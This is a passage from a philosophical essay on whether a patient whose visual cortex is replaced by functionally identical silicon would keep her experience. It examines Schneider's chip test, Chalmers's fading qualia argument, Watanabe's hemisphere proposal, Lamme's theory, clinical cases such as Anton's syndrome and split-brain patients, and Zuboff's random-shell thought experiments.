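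Kirk's later argument applies to epiphenomenalists, dualists who think the mind never acts on the body. According to a review of his book *Zombies and Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that anyone who takes zombies to be conceivable has to be an epiphenomenalist about qualia. These people also suppose that we notice, attend to and compare our qualia, which Kirk thinks is incompatible with epiphenomenalism. If noticing is something the brain does, then we can't notice qualia that have no physical effects. The difficulty is worse for Searle's patient, who has to notice that her visual qualia are gone while her brain does what it does when they are present.

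Searle cannot rely on either kind of dualism, because he holds that brains cause mental phenomena and that consciousness normally mediates between sensory input and behavior. He would therefore need living tissue to cause the patient's horror, but her only living tissue is doing what it does when she enjoys the view.

### The chip test

Some writers hope to settle the matter by asking people who have had the operation. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a "chip test" to find out whether silicon can support consciousness. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe how it works:

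1. Surgeons suppress the activity of one small part of a person's brain and let a chip do its work.
2. The person introspects and says whether any part of her experience has gone.
3. If something has gone, she reports it and the surgeons stop. If not, they continue with the next part.
4. The test succeeds if they replace the whole brain and she never detects a loss.

Schneider wants a test because she thinks silicon might not support consciousness. Carbon and silicon differ chemically in ways that matter to life, and they might also differ in ways that matter to consciousness. She also notes that much of the sophisticated processing in our own brains is unconscious, such as turning light into a three-dimensional scene. A brain full of chips might do all of its processing unconsciously. A person considering a silicon brain for its durability would want to know beforehand whether it would be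 conscious.

If the chips are perfect functional replacements, the test can't tell her. Suppose that what the patient says depends on the state of her speech unit:

report(*t*) = *h*(S(*t*))

V* puts S into the state that V would have put it into, so the report is the same as it would have been with living tissue. Nothing in this reasoning mentions experience. Let *R* be the report "nothing has changed" and *E* the hypothesis that her visual experience remains. The probability of *R* is some number *q* if *E* is true, and it is the same number *q* if *E* is false. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of *E* once we have heard the report is

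P(*E* | *R*) = *q*P(*E*) / [*q*P(*E*) + *q*(1 − P(*E*))] = P(*E*)

Someone who, like Block, starts by giving equal weight to the computations and to the mechanisms beneath them will therefore still give each 50% after the operation.

The patient may learn no more by looking inward than her listeners learn from what she says. If her belief that she sees depends on base 1 or base 2, it is as fixed as her report, and she will hold it whether or not silicon has failed. If it depends on base 3 in the way Searle's story needs, she discovers that silicon has failed but hears her own voice tell the surgeons that all is well, so they go on to the next chip.

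*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* also relies on reports. It predicts that if functionally identical silicon gradually replaces someone's neurons, the person will undergo "progressive depersonalization" while behaving as before. It also says that if the person's behaviour and self-reports stayed the same, this would be evidence against its framework. But if the silicon is functionally identical, the self-reports must stay the same. Either this predictable result already counts against the framework, before anyone has performed the operation, or unchanged self-reports are not evidence against it.

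### Whose word the doubter should trust

Udell and Schwitzgebel raise a problem that doesn't depend on predicting what the speech unit will do. People want the chip test because they wouldn't trust someone with a wholly silicon brain who said she was still conscious. If they did, they could just ask her. But then they seem to have no more reason to trust the same words from someone whose brain is half silicon, or nine-tenths.

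The answer might depend on what introspection is, so Udell and Schwitzgebel consider two views of it. Some philosophers think genuine introspection cannot be wrong, because a judgement about an experience contains the experience. A doubter who holds this view will say that the person with the silicon brain isn't really introspecting when she says she is conscious. But then the person halfway through the test might not be introspecting either. Other philosophers think introspection is a fallible process by which one part of the mind gathers information about another. A doubter who holds that view will say that the person with the silicon brain is mistaken, but someone halfway through could make the same mistake. Replacing the brain slowly doesn't rule this out, since people often fail to notice gradual changes.

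Schneider is willing to trust people's reports after a single small replacement, when nearly all of the brain is still alive. Udell and Schwitzgebel answer with a deliberately crude model, in which one module of the brain introspects by sending queries to the others. Suppose a chip replaces the region that normally produces the feeling of thirst. When the module queries that region, the chip returns the signal the old region would have sent, so the person concludes that she still feels thirsty. It makes no difference that the module is still living tissue, because it can work only with the signals it receives.

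Schneider allows that someone might build "sham" chips, which falsely signal to the rest of the brain that they are conscious, but she thinks this would be difficult and is unlikely. However, an engineer who copies all of a region's outputs will copy those signals too, without meaning to deceive anyone.

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Schwitzgebel applies the same objection to the series from Dave to Robot. Chalmers's argument is meant for people who are undecided about Robot, so they trust Dave but can't yet take Robot's word for anything. They could extend their trust in Dave along the series towards Robot, or their distrust of Robot back towards Dave, and Schwitzgebel sees no reason to prefer either. He adds that we should not be surprised if Joe is wrong about his experience, because whatever part of Joe's brain introspects gets the signals it would get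 if the experience were there. He makes a similar point against the dancing qualia argument, comparing Dave, once the silicon circuit has taken over, to someone who looks at a red tree through a mechanism that turns red light green. Nobody would expect that person to get the colour right, even with excellent eyes.

The objection does more damage to the chip test than to Chalmers's argument. Schneider wants to treat the report as evidence, but it is not evidence if it would have been the same whether or not consciousness was lost. Chalmers insists that it would have been the same, and relies instead on how unlikely it is that a rational, conscious person could be so wrong. He can also point out that Joe, unlike Robot, is conscious, so there is somebody there to be wrong. Schwitzgebel adds a simple explanation of how the mistake would come about, which makes it more plausible. Whether it is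 plausible enough depends partly on what happens to real patients.

### Joining a living hemisphere to a machine

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, has proposed a larger operation, which would replace one hemisphere of a living brain with a mechanical one. His laboratory argues on its university page that we can't tell whether a machine is conscious by observing it from outside or inspecting its mechanisms, so we have to connect our own brains to it and see for ourselves. A surgeon would first cut the three bundles of fibres that join the two halves of the cortex and insert a sheet of electrodes to read from and write to the cut fibres.

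Each hemisphere processes the opposite half of the visual field. In a lecture abstract (OIST, *Career Exploration*, 2020), Watanabe suggests that a person with one mechanical and one living hemisphere should check whether the left and right visual fields appear as a unified whole. He concludes that if they do, the mechanical hemisphere is conscious and its consciousness has joined with that of the living one.

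This conclusion depends on what Watanabe calls the "master-master" assumption, that each hemisphere of an intact brain produces its own visual experience. He infers this from patients whose hemispheres have been surgically separated, who seem to have two streams of consciousness. Without this assumption, the living hemisphere might produce experience of both halves of the scene, using signals from an unconscious machine. The machine would then be like an ordinary visual implant, which supplies signals that the brain turns into experience.

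The assumption does not solve the problem with reports. If the living hemisphere does the talking, it can describe the machine's half of the scene only from what comes through the electrodes. Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, says that if the machine is conscious, the person should sometimes be able to tell two objects apart by how they look even though the signals through the interface do not distinguish them. He admits that this seems to violate the laws of physics.

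Information theory makes the difficulty precise. Let *X* be the object in the machine's half of the visual field, *C* everything that crosses the interface, and *R* what the living hemisphere reports. If *X* can affect *R* only through *C*, then

I(*X*; *R*) ≤ I(*X*; *C*)

where I is the information, in bits, that one quantity carries about another. Suppose that the object is equally likely to be a cup or a ball, and that the person always names it correctly. Her report carries one bit about the object, so at least one bit must have crossed the interface. An unconscious machine could have sent that bit. If nothing about the object crosses, she can only guess.

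To resolve this, Watanabe hypothesizes that consciousness consists of chaotic fluctuations in neural activity. Each small disturbance spreads through the whole system, but nobody could trace a fluctuation back to its source without knowing the starting state of every neuron with infinite precision. He infers that the fluctuations passing between the hemispheres are not information in the normal sense. But if they let the living hemisphere name the cup correctly, they carry information about the cup, however hard it is to decode. There may also be a simpler explanation of how people with intact brains can describe both sides of a scene when the hemispheres do not exchange everything. One hemisphere could send the other only the detail that the person is attending to at the moment.

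He also suggests a version for laboratory animals with two living hemispheres. Experimenters would replace the natural connection with an artificial one that can filter out the fluctuations, then test whether the animal can still match an object on its left with one on its right. If it could do so only with the fluctuations, they would be carrying something the task requires. That would be an interesting discovery about what the fluctuations do, but an artificial source of fluctuations might do it too.

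Watanabe has since developed the proposal into a procedure for moving a person's mind into a machine, which Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* (2022) describes as still theoretical. Both he and Schneider would need the living part of the brain to detect whether the artificial part is conscious, but the living part's only evidence is the artificial part's effects.

### What an imperfect replacement could reveal

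Schneider doesn't expect silicon chips to match neurons in microscopic detail, and Watanabe's mechanical hemisphere would be a simulation built from a hypothesis about how brains work. Real devices would have faults, and a fault can cause the patient to report a loss. If V* wrongly sends 0 when the lamp is green, S will prepare to say "dark", and the patient will tell her doctors that she can't see green lamps. Schneider accepts that one such failure would suggest an engineering error rather than a problem with silicon itself. Only a long record of failures would make us suspect the silicon.

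Even a long record of complaints would not show that the material matters in its own right. A functionalist and a biological theorist agree about which signal the faulty device sends and what that signal does to S, so both expect the same complaint. They disagree about what the patient experiences when she doesn't complain. Repeated failure of the devices would support the view that silicon can't do a neuron's job, which Cao suspects and Searle takes for granted.

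Researchers could still learn from faulty devices which properties of the tissue have a functional role. Suppose patients keep reporting that the right side looks blank until engineers enable the device to release a certain chemical. The chemical must have been affecting the rest of the brain, so a device without it was never a functional replacement. Or a patient might reach accurately for the lamp while saying that she sees nothing there. The device would then be sending the necessary signals to M but not to S, and researchers could find out which signals people depend on to describe their experience.

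Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest another modest use for the chip test. Some theorists, including those who accept integrated information theory, care about a brain's intermediate organisation as well as its behaviour. An artificial brain installed all at once might behave correctly while relying mostly on signals that only travel forwards. Gradual replacement might reveal this, because each chip has to work with the parts around it. A theorist who already knows which organisation matters could use the test to check that the patient still has it.

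Suppose engineers confirmed that V* was sending S exactly the physical signals that V would have sent, with no chemical or other effect missing, and the patient sincerely said that she had gone blind. S would then not be in the state that its physical inputs should have produced. Neither functionalists nor biological theorists predict this, but a dualist who thinks the soul acts on the brain might.

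## Whether a rational person could lose sight without noticing

With the device in place, the living parts of the patient's brain are in the states they would be in if she saw the red lamp. If she has lost her sight, she sincerely but wrongly believes that she sees the lamp, whereas Searle's patient secretly knows about the loss. Chalmers thinks a rational, attentive person is very unlikely to be so wrong about her own experience. Whether he is right depends on how such a mistake could come about and on whether real people make similar mistakes.

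### How introspection could miss the change

In 2010, Schwitzgebel described an earlier version of the crude model of introspection that he and Udell later used against the chip test. He imagined an introspection module near the front of the brain that receives signals from the visual cortex at the back. If someone altered the back of the brain in a way that radically changed the person's experience but left the signals to the front the same, the module would not detect the change, and Schwitzgebel finds nothing absurd in this.

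Schwitzgebel compares the dancing qualia case to a brain in a vat. Suppose a scientist removes a woman's brain while she sleeps and connects it to a computer that supplies the signals her eyes and ears would have supplied. She wakes up believing she is in her kitchen. We would not call her unobservant, because the scientist has arranged things so that she couldn't discover the mistake however careful she was. He thinks the dancing qualia case is just as rigged against introspection.

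The scientist can take away the woman's kitchen and leave her beliefs about it because the two are separate. The comparison works only if, as the model assumes, an experience is similarly separate from the introspective judgement that one is having it. Zuboff denies this, because he thinks the look of a lamp consists partly in how the rest of the brain is ready to respond. He would say that if the signals to the front of the brain were the same, the person's experience had not changed either. The model explains how the patient could be mistaken if her visual experience takes place in the visual cortex and other parts of her brain merely detect it, but we would still need a reason to think that experience works this way.

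### Lamme's theory of local recurrent processing

The Dutch neuroscientist Victor Lamme has proposed a theory of consciousness that would supply such a reason. When someone looks at a lamp, he distinguishes three stages in the brain's response:

1. **The forward sweep.** Signals travel from the first visual area of the cortex to later ones, which respond to features such as shape and colour. This takes roughly a tenth of a second. Lamme thinks it is unconscious, even though it can be enough to start a response.
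2. **Local recurrent processing.** The later visual areas send signals back to the earlier ones, and the areas go on influencing each other.
3. **Widespread recurrent processing.** The exchange spreads to areas at the front and sides of the brain that are involved in attention, memory and the control of action. The person can now say what she sees.

Lamme holds that visual experience begins at stage 2. Other neuroscientists, such as Stanislas Dehaene, associate it with activity that connects groups of neurons across the whole brain, which is closer to stage 3.

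If Lamme is right, a person with a healthy brain can have experiences without introspective access to them. When a man looks down a crowded street, many faces and shop signs may set off local recurrent processing in his visual areas, but only a few can engage the rest of his brain at once. He would then have visual experience of things that he could not report or remember a second later. Mogensen notes that local theories of this kind give us reason to doubt what Chalmers assumes about our knowledge of our own experience.

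The man in the street has experience that he can't report. Lamme's theory also allows that the patient could report experience that she doesn't have, because it makes experience and reports depend on different processes. Suppose that signals inside the patient's device travel only forwards, but that it still sends the speech unit S and the movement unit M what her visual cortex would have sent. The device has no local recurrent processing, so by Lamme's standard she has no visual experience, even though S still prepares to say "red".

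But an engineer could also build a device with the same feedback loops as the old tissue, and none of the three stages is defined by what the loops are made of. Someone who thinks the device's inner organisation matters can therefore appeal to Lamme's theory, as they could to integrated information theory. Lamme's theory does not support the view that even a silicon copy of every loop would contribute nothing to consciousness.

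### Disagreements about ordinary experience

Schwitzgebel has another reason to think Joe, the half-silicon man at the basketball game, could be badly mistaken about what he experiences. He thinks many ordinary people are badly mistaken about their own experience. Some say they experience a great deal of detail at any moment, including the whole visual field, background sounds and the pressure of their shoes. Others say they experience only the few things they are attending to, so a woman absorbed in a book feels nothing in her feet.

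According to Schwitzgebel, at least one of these groups must be very wrong about what its own experience is like, since they aren't just using words differently and their experiences don't differ radically. Someone might think a refrigerator's light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door. He suggests we could make a similar mistake about feeling our shoes. We feel them whenever we check, but perhaps that is because checking produces the feeling.

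If he is right, sane and intelligent people may not be reliable judges of how rich their experience is. But the two groups disagree about what they experience when they are not paying attention, and they agree that they feel their shoes once they attend to them. The patient with half an artificial visual cortex is attending to the lamp on her right when she says that it looks the same as the other one. Chalmers's principle covers only attentive people, so it is compatible with widespread mistakes about what people experience without attention.

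Clinical cases might be closer to the patient's. For each, we need to know what the person gets wrong and whether the loss affects anything the person says or does. The patient's supposed loss doesn't affect what she says or does.

### Anton's syndrome

People with Anton's syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual cortex, but insist that they can see. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes a woman of 83 who had suffered strokes in the visual cortex on both sides of her brain. She denied that she had lost her sight, invented descriptions of her surroundings, and walked into objects.

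Romozzi, Lucioli and colleagues (2022), in *Anton syndrome*, report on a man of the same age with similar damage. His pupils still reacted to light and his eyes moved normally, but he did not make eye contact. He had also lost the menace reflex, which makes people blink when something rushes towards their eyes. Doctors found a defect in every quarter of his visual field. He nevertheless claimed he could see.

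These patients are conscious, and they can hear a question about their sight and answer it. They may be completely wrong about their own experience, or some of them may have vivid visual imagery and mistake it for sight. A woman who imagines a nurse by the door and thinks she sees one is right that she is having some kind of visual experience, even though she isn't seeing a nurse. Chalmers says only that such patients *likely* have no visual experience.

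Nobody knows why people with Anton syndrome deny their blindness. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* lists memory loss or confusion as one explanation, and trouble with a "visual monitor" as another. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* suggests that the cause is more often a disconnection between some brain regions, due to damage to the white matter that links them.

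Whichever explanation is right, the woman's blindness showed in her behavior. She walked into objects because she was not getting the visual signals she needed to avoid them. The patient with the device walks around the same objects, because M receives everything it would have received from living tissue.

### Rationality and pathology

Chalmers thinks people who deny their blindness do not count against his principle, because they are not fully rational. Once the mechanisms that form someone's beliefs are impaired, he says, the person could believe anything, even that he is Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, talks sensibly, draws reasonable conclusions from his beliefs, and does not make up stories to cover gaps in what he knows.

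This is a fair description of someone whose denial is due to general confusion, but it fits less well if the fault is confined to one part of the brain. In *Anosognosia for cerebral achromatopsia*, von Arx, Müri and colleagues (2010) followed a man who had lost his colour vision through brain damage and at first did not realise it. They recorded his eye movements in three experiments and found that he was severely impaired at using colour in everyday tasks. As his colour vision improved over the next two months, he became *more* aware that something was wrong with it. Colours seemed normal to him again only when his colour vision had almost fully recovered.

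Because the two problems appeared together and cleared up together, von Arx and colleagues suggest that both came from the same damaged region. Perhaps people need a partly working colour area to notice that colour is missing. If so, this man could miss a large loss without being generally irrational, because he lacked the specific information he needed to notice it. The case makes Schwitzgebel's explanation of introspective mistakes more credible, though it is a single case and the loss was obvious in how the man used his eyes.

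Block's objection that Joe's introspection is misfiring concerns a different part of Chalmers's reply, the claim that Joe has no "functional pathology". According to Mogensen, Block says in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) that this claim begs the question, because it assumes that functional organisation alone determines whether something is pathological.

Suppose someone disconnects a car's fuel gauge from the tank and connects it to a device that imitates the signal from a half-full tank. The needle points to "half full", but the tank is empty. A mechanic who tests how the needle responds to signals will find nothing wrong, while a driver who runs out of fuel will say that the gauge doesn't work. Chalmers judges Joe's introspection as the mechanic judges the needle, and Block judges it as the driver does.

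The ambiguity affects Chalmers's principle, which covers only people who are cognitively unimpaired. If "unimpaired" means that their cognitive mechanisms respond normally to the signals they receive, the principle applies to Joe and to the patient, but someone who thinks living tissue matters has no reason to accept it for brains that contain silicon. If it means that their introspection keeps track of their experience, the principle is hard to deny. But it then doesn't apply to anyone whose experience has faded unnoticed, so it can't show that such people are unlikely to exist.

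Chalmers could defend the mechanic's standard by pointing out that doctors use it too. They discover that someone's introspection is impaired when they find something the person can't do, or beliefs that don't fit together. No doctor has had to diagnose an impairment in someone who passed every possible test. His opponents can answer that doctors have no other way to make a diagnosis. Given Block's objection, then, Chalmers can't settle the matter by definition, but the objection doesn't show that an impairment with no functional sign has ever occurred or could occur.

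### Speech cut off from vision

Some brain injuries leave vision working but disconnect it from speech. In *Disconnexion Syndromes in Animals and Man*, Geschwind attributed a range of disorders to broken connections between brain regions, including those of patients who cannot identify colours and patients who give invented answers. Geschwind and Fusillo (1966) repeatedly studied one patient over several months who could write but not read, and who could not match spoken colour names to the colours shown.

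Zuboff takes a more dramatic case from Geschwind's work. Damage between the visual cortex and the speech centre prevents a man from talking about what he sees. He sincerely says either that he is blind or that he sees something quite different from what is there. But he still uses vision to move around and handle things, because his visual cortex remains connected to the parts of his brain that control movement.

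This happens even though it sounds impossible, so the remainder position, which sounds impossible too, may also describe something that could happen. Zuboff replies that the cases differ crucially. In his view, the man is in two visual states at once, one guiding his movements and the other informing his speech. Both states belong to him, but in each it seems to him that it is the only one, so he can be in both without knowing it.

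The man is therefore divided, and we can tell because what he does with his hands conflicts with what he says. A perfect replacement for the visual cortex would produce no such conflict. The table below shows the difference in the three-part brain when a red lamp is on. As before, 1 is the signal for red and 0 the signal for no lamp.

| Condition | Signal to S | Signal to M | What the person says | What the hand does |
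|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal vision | 1 | 1 | "Red" | Pulls the lever |
| Connection from V to S cut | 0 | 1 | "Dark" | Pulls the lever |
| V destroyed | 0 | 0 | "Dark" | Stays still |
| V destroyed, with denial of blindness | 0 | 0 | "Red", or some other colour | Stays still |
| V replaced by V* | 1 | 1 | "Red" | Pulls the lever |

In the row for denial of blindness, S doesn't follow its usual rule that 0 leads to "dark". Either S is damaged too, or it is getting a misleading signal from somewhere other than V. Nobody disputes that the row for V* is the same as the row for normal vision. The disagreement is about whether the person in the last row has any visual experience.

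Zuboff's divided man can also be interpreted another way. When he describes something that isn't there, his speech centre may simply be producing plausible words without any corresponding visual state. He would then have one visual experience, the one that guides his hands, and a false belief about it. He would be wrong about his own experience because the usual signal doesn't reach his speech centre, which is roughly how Schwitzgebel thinks introspection goes wrong. But Zuboff's main point doesn't depend on how many visual states the man has, because on either account the mismatch between what his hands do and what he says shows that something is wrong.

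Not everyone whose speech loses touch with vision makes such a mistake. Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues (2019), in *Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming*, studied a man they call RDS, who had a stroke at the back of the left side of his brain. The stroke damaged the colour regions on that side and cut off the matching regions on the right side from the language system. They gave him several tasks with colours other than black, white and grey:

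| Task | RDS | People of similar age |
|---|---|---|
| Name a patch of colour | 34% correct | 93% correct |
| Hear a colour name and pick the disc that contains it | 76% correct | 99% correct |
| Pick the disc whose two halves belong to the same colour category | 80% correct | 90% correct |

RDS could sort colours much better than he could name them. When he had to name one, he often hesitated and reasoned his way to an answer, saying, for example, that a patch was the colour of blood, so it must be red. He reported no change in how colours looked to him after the stroke, and as far as anyone can tell, he was right. He also knew that he had trouble finding the names. So a broken connection between vision and speech can leave someone's beliefs about their own experience intact.

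People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but use wrong or invented words and have difficulty understanding others. Many do not seem to notice their mistakes. Their poor understanding of speech may explain this, because noticing a wrong word requires understanding it. This failure of self-knowledge concerns what they are saying rather than how anything looks or feels to them, and it is obvious to anyone who talks with them.

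### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres. Afterwards, the speaking left hemisphere no longer gets its usual information about the left half of the visual field. *Visual integration across fixation* describes the classic result. If an experimenter briefly shows the patient a picture on the left, the patient says he saw nothing, but his left hand can draw the object. What he says conflicts with what his hand does, as in Zuboff's case.

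Despite this, these patients generally seem normal in everyday life and say they feel unchanged by the operation. *Split-Brain*, a review of the research, calls this a paradox, but adds that nobody has systematically observed their behaviour outside the laboratory in much detail.

One experiment in *Visual integration across fixation* resembles the test with the two lamps. A split-brain patient known as DDC looked at a central point while the experimenters showed him one item on each side, and he had to say whether the two items matched. He did very poorly but was very confident that he was doing well. So a person can make mistakes when comparing the two halves of his visual field without noticing that anything is wrong.

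This makes the half-replaced patient's confidence seem less strange. However, DDC's difficulty shows in his answers, which are often wrong about the items in front of him, while the patient would always say correctly whether the lamps matched. Her only mistake, if she makes one, is about how the lamp on the right looks to her. DDC could also combine information from the two sides when the experimenters made him do it deliberately, one step at a time. No similar procedure would help her, because every step would rely on the same signals her own tissue would have produced.

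### The man who named colours he said he could not see

Carota and Calabrese (2013), in *The achromatic 'philosophical zombie'*, tested a man whose strokes had left him with vision he described as colourless. He could still name colours far better than by guessing. According to *Discover* magazine, he correctly named the colours of most of several hundred circles, each of which could be any of twelve colours. He rated his confidence in each answer and tended to be more confident when he was right.

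Carota and Calabrese compare him to a philosophical zombie. If his vision is colourless, information about colour affects what he says without giving him any experience of colour. A defender of the remainder position thinks the same thing happens when the device makes the patient say "red". It would also go against the idea that people can use the right colour words only if they experience colour.

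But Carota and Calabrese also say that he does not *know* that he sees colours, which suggests that he does experience them and is wrong to think that his vision is colourless. His confidence fits this interpretation fairly well, since he could tell when he was likely to be right. However, an unconscious signal could have produced that confidence by making some answers come more easily than others. The experiment doesn't show whether he uses colour without experiencing it and knows that he doesn't experience it, or experiences colour and denies it.

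*Discover* points out that he doesn't behave exactly like someone with normal colour vision, because he says that he sees no colours. A zombie would say that the circles looked red and blue. So even in this case, he clearly differs in function from a person who sees colours normally.

### Colour loss in half of the visual field

Damage on one side of the brain can remove colour from only half of what someone sees. According to *Assessing higher-order visual functions*, this loss often goes undetected unless someone tests for it. The best test is to move a coloured object across the middle of the patient's visual field. When the object passes from the affected half to the normal half, its colour suddenly stands out.

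This is probably the closest natural counterpart to Zuboff's story about the mad surgeon. These patients show that one side of a person's vision can lose its colour without anyone realising for some time. But a simple test reveals their loss, whereas if a doctor moved a red lamp from right to left in front of the half-replaced patient, she would say that it looked the same all the way across.

### Viewers who missed the loss of colour

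People with healthy brains can also overlook a great deal. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) gave 160 people virtual reality headsets that tracked their eyes. The participants looked around realistic scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal, with no set task. The last scene was in full colour for seven seconds. Over the next five seconds, the colour drained from everything except a circle that stayed centred on the person's gaze. Everything outside the circle then stayed grey for the final eight seconds.

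The experimenters then asked a series of questions, beginning with whether the participant had noticed anything strange and ending with whether anything had been different about the colours. They counted participants as unaware only if those participants answered no to every question and later confirmed that they had missed the change.

| Distance from the point of gaze to the edge of the coloured area | Share of viewers who missed the change |
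|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

Each group had 40 people. A circle with a radius of 10° covers less than 5% of the visual field, so nearly a third of the first group did not notice that more than 95% of their visual field had turned grey.

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues told 20 people to look out for the loss of colour. This attention helped, but on average they still missed the loss about half the time when the coloured circle had a radius of 37.5°, which is less than a third of the visual field in everyday viewing.

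It is tempting to say that the viewers' experience lost most of its colour and they failed to realise it. But the experimenters changed the picture, and we cannot assume that the viewers' experience changed in the same way. There are at least four possibilities:

- The viewers' experience turned mostly grey, and they did not notice.
- They had little or no colour experience away from the centre of their gaze in the first place, so removing the colour made little difference.
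- Their brains filled in the missing colour, so their experience stayed colourful.
- They noticed the grey at the time but forgot it before the experimenters asked.

If their brains filled in the colour, the viewers were right about their experience even though they were wrong about the picture. If they had little colour experience there to begin with, they may have been wrong about their experience all their lives, since most people think their whole visual field is colourful. Cohen and colleagues favour the view that people are aware of much less colour than they believe. They think it unlikely that the viewers noticed such a large change and immediately forgot it, but admit that it may be logically impossible for an experiment like theirs to separate these explanations. Someone who accepts Lamme's theory could add that the viewers experienced the grey but could not remember or report it.

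A small later study suggests that memory has some role. Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, had 12 people learn several scenes in virtual reality. Just before the colour disappeared, six of them saw a neighbouring view from a scene they knew, and the other six saw plain grey. Two of the six who had seen the familiar view noticed the missing colour, and none of the others did.

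On several of these interpretations, rational people with healthy brains are seriously wrong about how colourful their experience is. This makes the patient's supposed mistake easier to accept than the clinical cases alone would, because Chalmers can't dismiss the viewers as irrational. He can still say that they weren't attending to the edges of the scene. When Cohen and colleagues replayed the scene and told them what to look for, they all saw the grey and were astonished to have missed it. The patient, however, is looking straight at the lamp when she makes her mistake, and no instruction would let her correct it.

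### Where the losses show

The table below compares these cases with the patient as the remainder position describes her. Where the evidence allows more than one account of what the person gets wrong, the table gives the one most favorable to the remainder position.

| Case | What the person may be wrong about | Where the loss or division shows |
|---|---|---|
| Anton's syndrome | Whether they see at all | They walk into things and don't blink at threats |
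| Unnoticed loss of colour vision | Whether they still see colours | Their eye movements show that they can't use colour |
| Speech cut off from vision | What they see, or whether they see | Their words don't match their movements |
| Wernicke's aphasia | Whether they are using the right words | Listeners can't follow them, and they misunderstand others |
| Split brain | Whether they saw a picture, or how well they can compare two | Their words don't match what the left hand does, and their comparisons are often wrong |
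| Colour names without reported colour | Possibly whether they experience colour | They say that their vision is colourless |
| Colour loss in half of the visual field | Whether both sides look equally colourful | Colour stands out when an object crosses the middle |
| Healthy viewers in virtual reality | How much colour they experience | They see the grey once somebody points it out |
| The patient with a functional replacement | Whether she sees the lamp | Nowhere |

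These cases make it very likely that people can be wrong about large parts of their experience, including some people who are neither confused nor ill. So we can't reject the remainder position just because it implies that a conscious person is badly mistaken about what she sees. But in every case, the loss or division shows up in what the person says or does, or would do if tested in the right way, so none is an example of two people who function alike but differ in experience.

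A defender can reply that we should not expect to find a recorded case of someone making a mistake about their experience that has no functional sign. Doctors and psychologists discover mistakes about experience through signs such as a bruised shin or a wrong answer, so nobody would write a case report about a mistake without any. Chalmers therefore can't treat the lack of recorded cases as much evidence that such mistakes never happen.

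The defender might go further by combining two of the cases. People with Anton's syndrome believe they see when they do not. The man with colourless vision could, on one interpretation, use information about colour without experiencing it. If the belief and the ability can each exist without the experience, perhaps someone could have both without it. The patient is in this state, according to the remainder position.

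Combining the two cases removes our reasons for describing either one as we do. We think the woman with Anton's syndrome is blind because she walks into objects, even though she claims she can see. We think the man may lack colour experience because he says he does, even though he names colours correctly. The patient, however, walks around the objects and says she sees them. Neither her behaviour nor her testimony suggests that anything is missing, so anyone who thinks she is blind has to rely entirely on what they believe about the device.

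## Replacement parts that only supply the right signals

Zuboff thinks the patient still sees as long as the rest of her brain gets the signals her visual cortex would have sent. His view also relies on a belief about the device, but only about what it sends. It should not matter how the device produces the signals, so it could produce them by luck or play them from a recording. A critic can then ask why the same would not hold for every other part of the brain, until the patient's head contains only recordings.

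Devices like these are not functional replacements, because a functional replacement must also be able to respond correctly to inputs it never actually receives. The table shows the difference in the three-part brain while the red lamp is on.

| What is in V's place | Signal it sends | Signal it would have sent for a green lamp |
|---|---|---|
| The living visual unit V | 1 | 2 |
| The functional replacement V* | 1 | 2 |
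| A recording from an earlier afternoon with the red lamp | 1 | 1 |
| A random device that happens to match V | 1 | 0, 1 or 2, by chance |

Only the arriving signal affects the speech unit S and the movement unit M, so they go into the same states in every row. If the patient's experience differs between the rows, it must depend on something about V's place besides the signal.

### Zuboff's random shells

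Zuboff imagines replacing the visual cortex with an empty shell. Energy moves at random over the shell's surface and flows into the surrounding nerves. This would usually cause chaos, but he supposes that surgeons try it countless times and considers the one case in which the shell happens to send exactly what the visual cortex would have sent. In the three-part brain, a device that picked 0, 1 or 2 at random would match a given sequence of ten signals about once in 59,000 attempts. Matching a real visual cortex would be far less likely, but his argument only requires that a match be possible.

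He concludes that the patient's visual experience would be the same as it would have been with her own cortex. We might hesitate to say that she *sees* the lamp, because her experience isn't reliably connected to it, but the lamp looks the same to her.

Zuboff gives a different verdict when the shell replaces a whole hemisphere. That hemisphere's mental functions are gone, along with their experience. The other hemisphere still receives its usual signals, so it has the mistaken impression that everything is normal. It keeps the whole visual field, even though the shell has replaced half the visual cortex, because its own functions still respond to both sides of the scene. He compares this to the man whose speech was disconnected from his vision, although in that case one function was blind while another could see, and here one hemisphere's functions no longer exist.

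Finally, Zuboff imagines replacing the whole brain with a shell. The shell does nothing with the signals it receives from the nerves, and it randomly stimulates the nerves that lead to the muscles. In one of countless trials, the body talks and moves exactly like a normal person. Zuboff thinks it has no mind, not even unconscious beliefs. Many different states of mind could have produced those movements, but random stimulation produced them instead.

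The verdicts differ because Zuboff distinguishes between affecting a mental function and being one. On his view, the visual cortex only affects mental functions, so anything that affects them in the same way can replace it. Speech and thought are themselves mental functions, so a shell that only reproduces their effects does not preserve them.

### Whether the distinction is principled

Zuboff's account of experience gives him a reason for this distinction beyond wanting to avoid attributing a mind to a mindless body. He holds that how the lamp looks to the patient consists in how the patient is ready to respond to it, and this readiness depends on what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. Replacing the visual cortex with a shell leaves S and M as ready to respond as before. A shell that replaces the whole brain isn't ready to respond to anything. If the nurse had asked a different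 question, a sensible answer would have taken another stroke of luck.

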